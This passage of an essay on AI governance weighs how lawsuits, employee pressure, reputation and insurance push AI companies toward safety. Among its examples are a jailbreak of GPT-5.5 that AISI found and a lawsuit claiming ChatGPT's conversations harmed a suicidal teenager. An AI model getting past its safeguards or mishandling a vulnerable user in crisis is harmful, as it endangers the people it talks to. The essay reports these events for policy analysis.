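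Defenders of disclosure can reply that companies respond to pressure even when nobody can give them orders. Within days of a public protest, Google DeepMind promised to release the code for AlphaFold 3. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found the jailbreak. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with him, and the company said its newer model handled mental health crises better. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the improvement, but the prospect of more lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep working on the problem.

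Employees can apply pressure too. The Axios report found staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who thought their companies should stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed training one model to improve security. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that managers sometimes act on risks before a regulator tells them to.

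This pressure depends on people learning about a problem and knowing who is responsible. METR chose not to compare companies, which makes it hard for customers to reward the safest one, and a company that can withdraw silently from an assessment faces little embarrassment. Lawsuits usually follow an injury, so they are a poor remedy for a harm too large to compensate. Reputation works best for products that people can stop buying, and customers can't boycott an internal model that they don't know about.

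Insurance could make disclosure matter before anyone is hurt. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the proposed FRONTIER Act, an American bill that would create independent verifiers to judge whether companies keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. It predicts that auditors and eventually insurers will enter the field. An insurer that read a bad audit could raise the price of cover or refuse it, although a company rich enough to do without insurance could still release the model.
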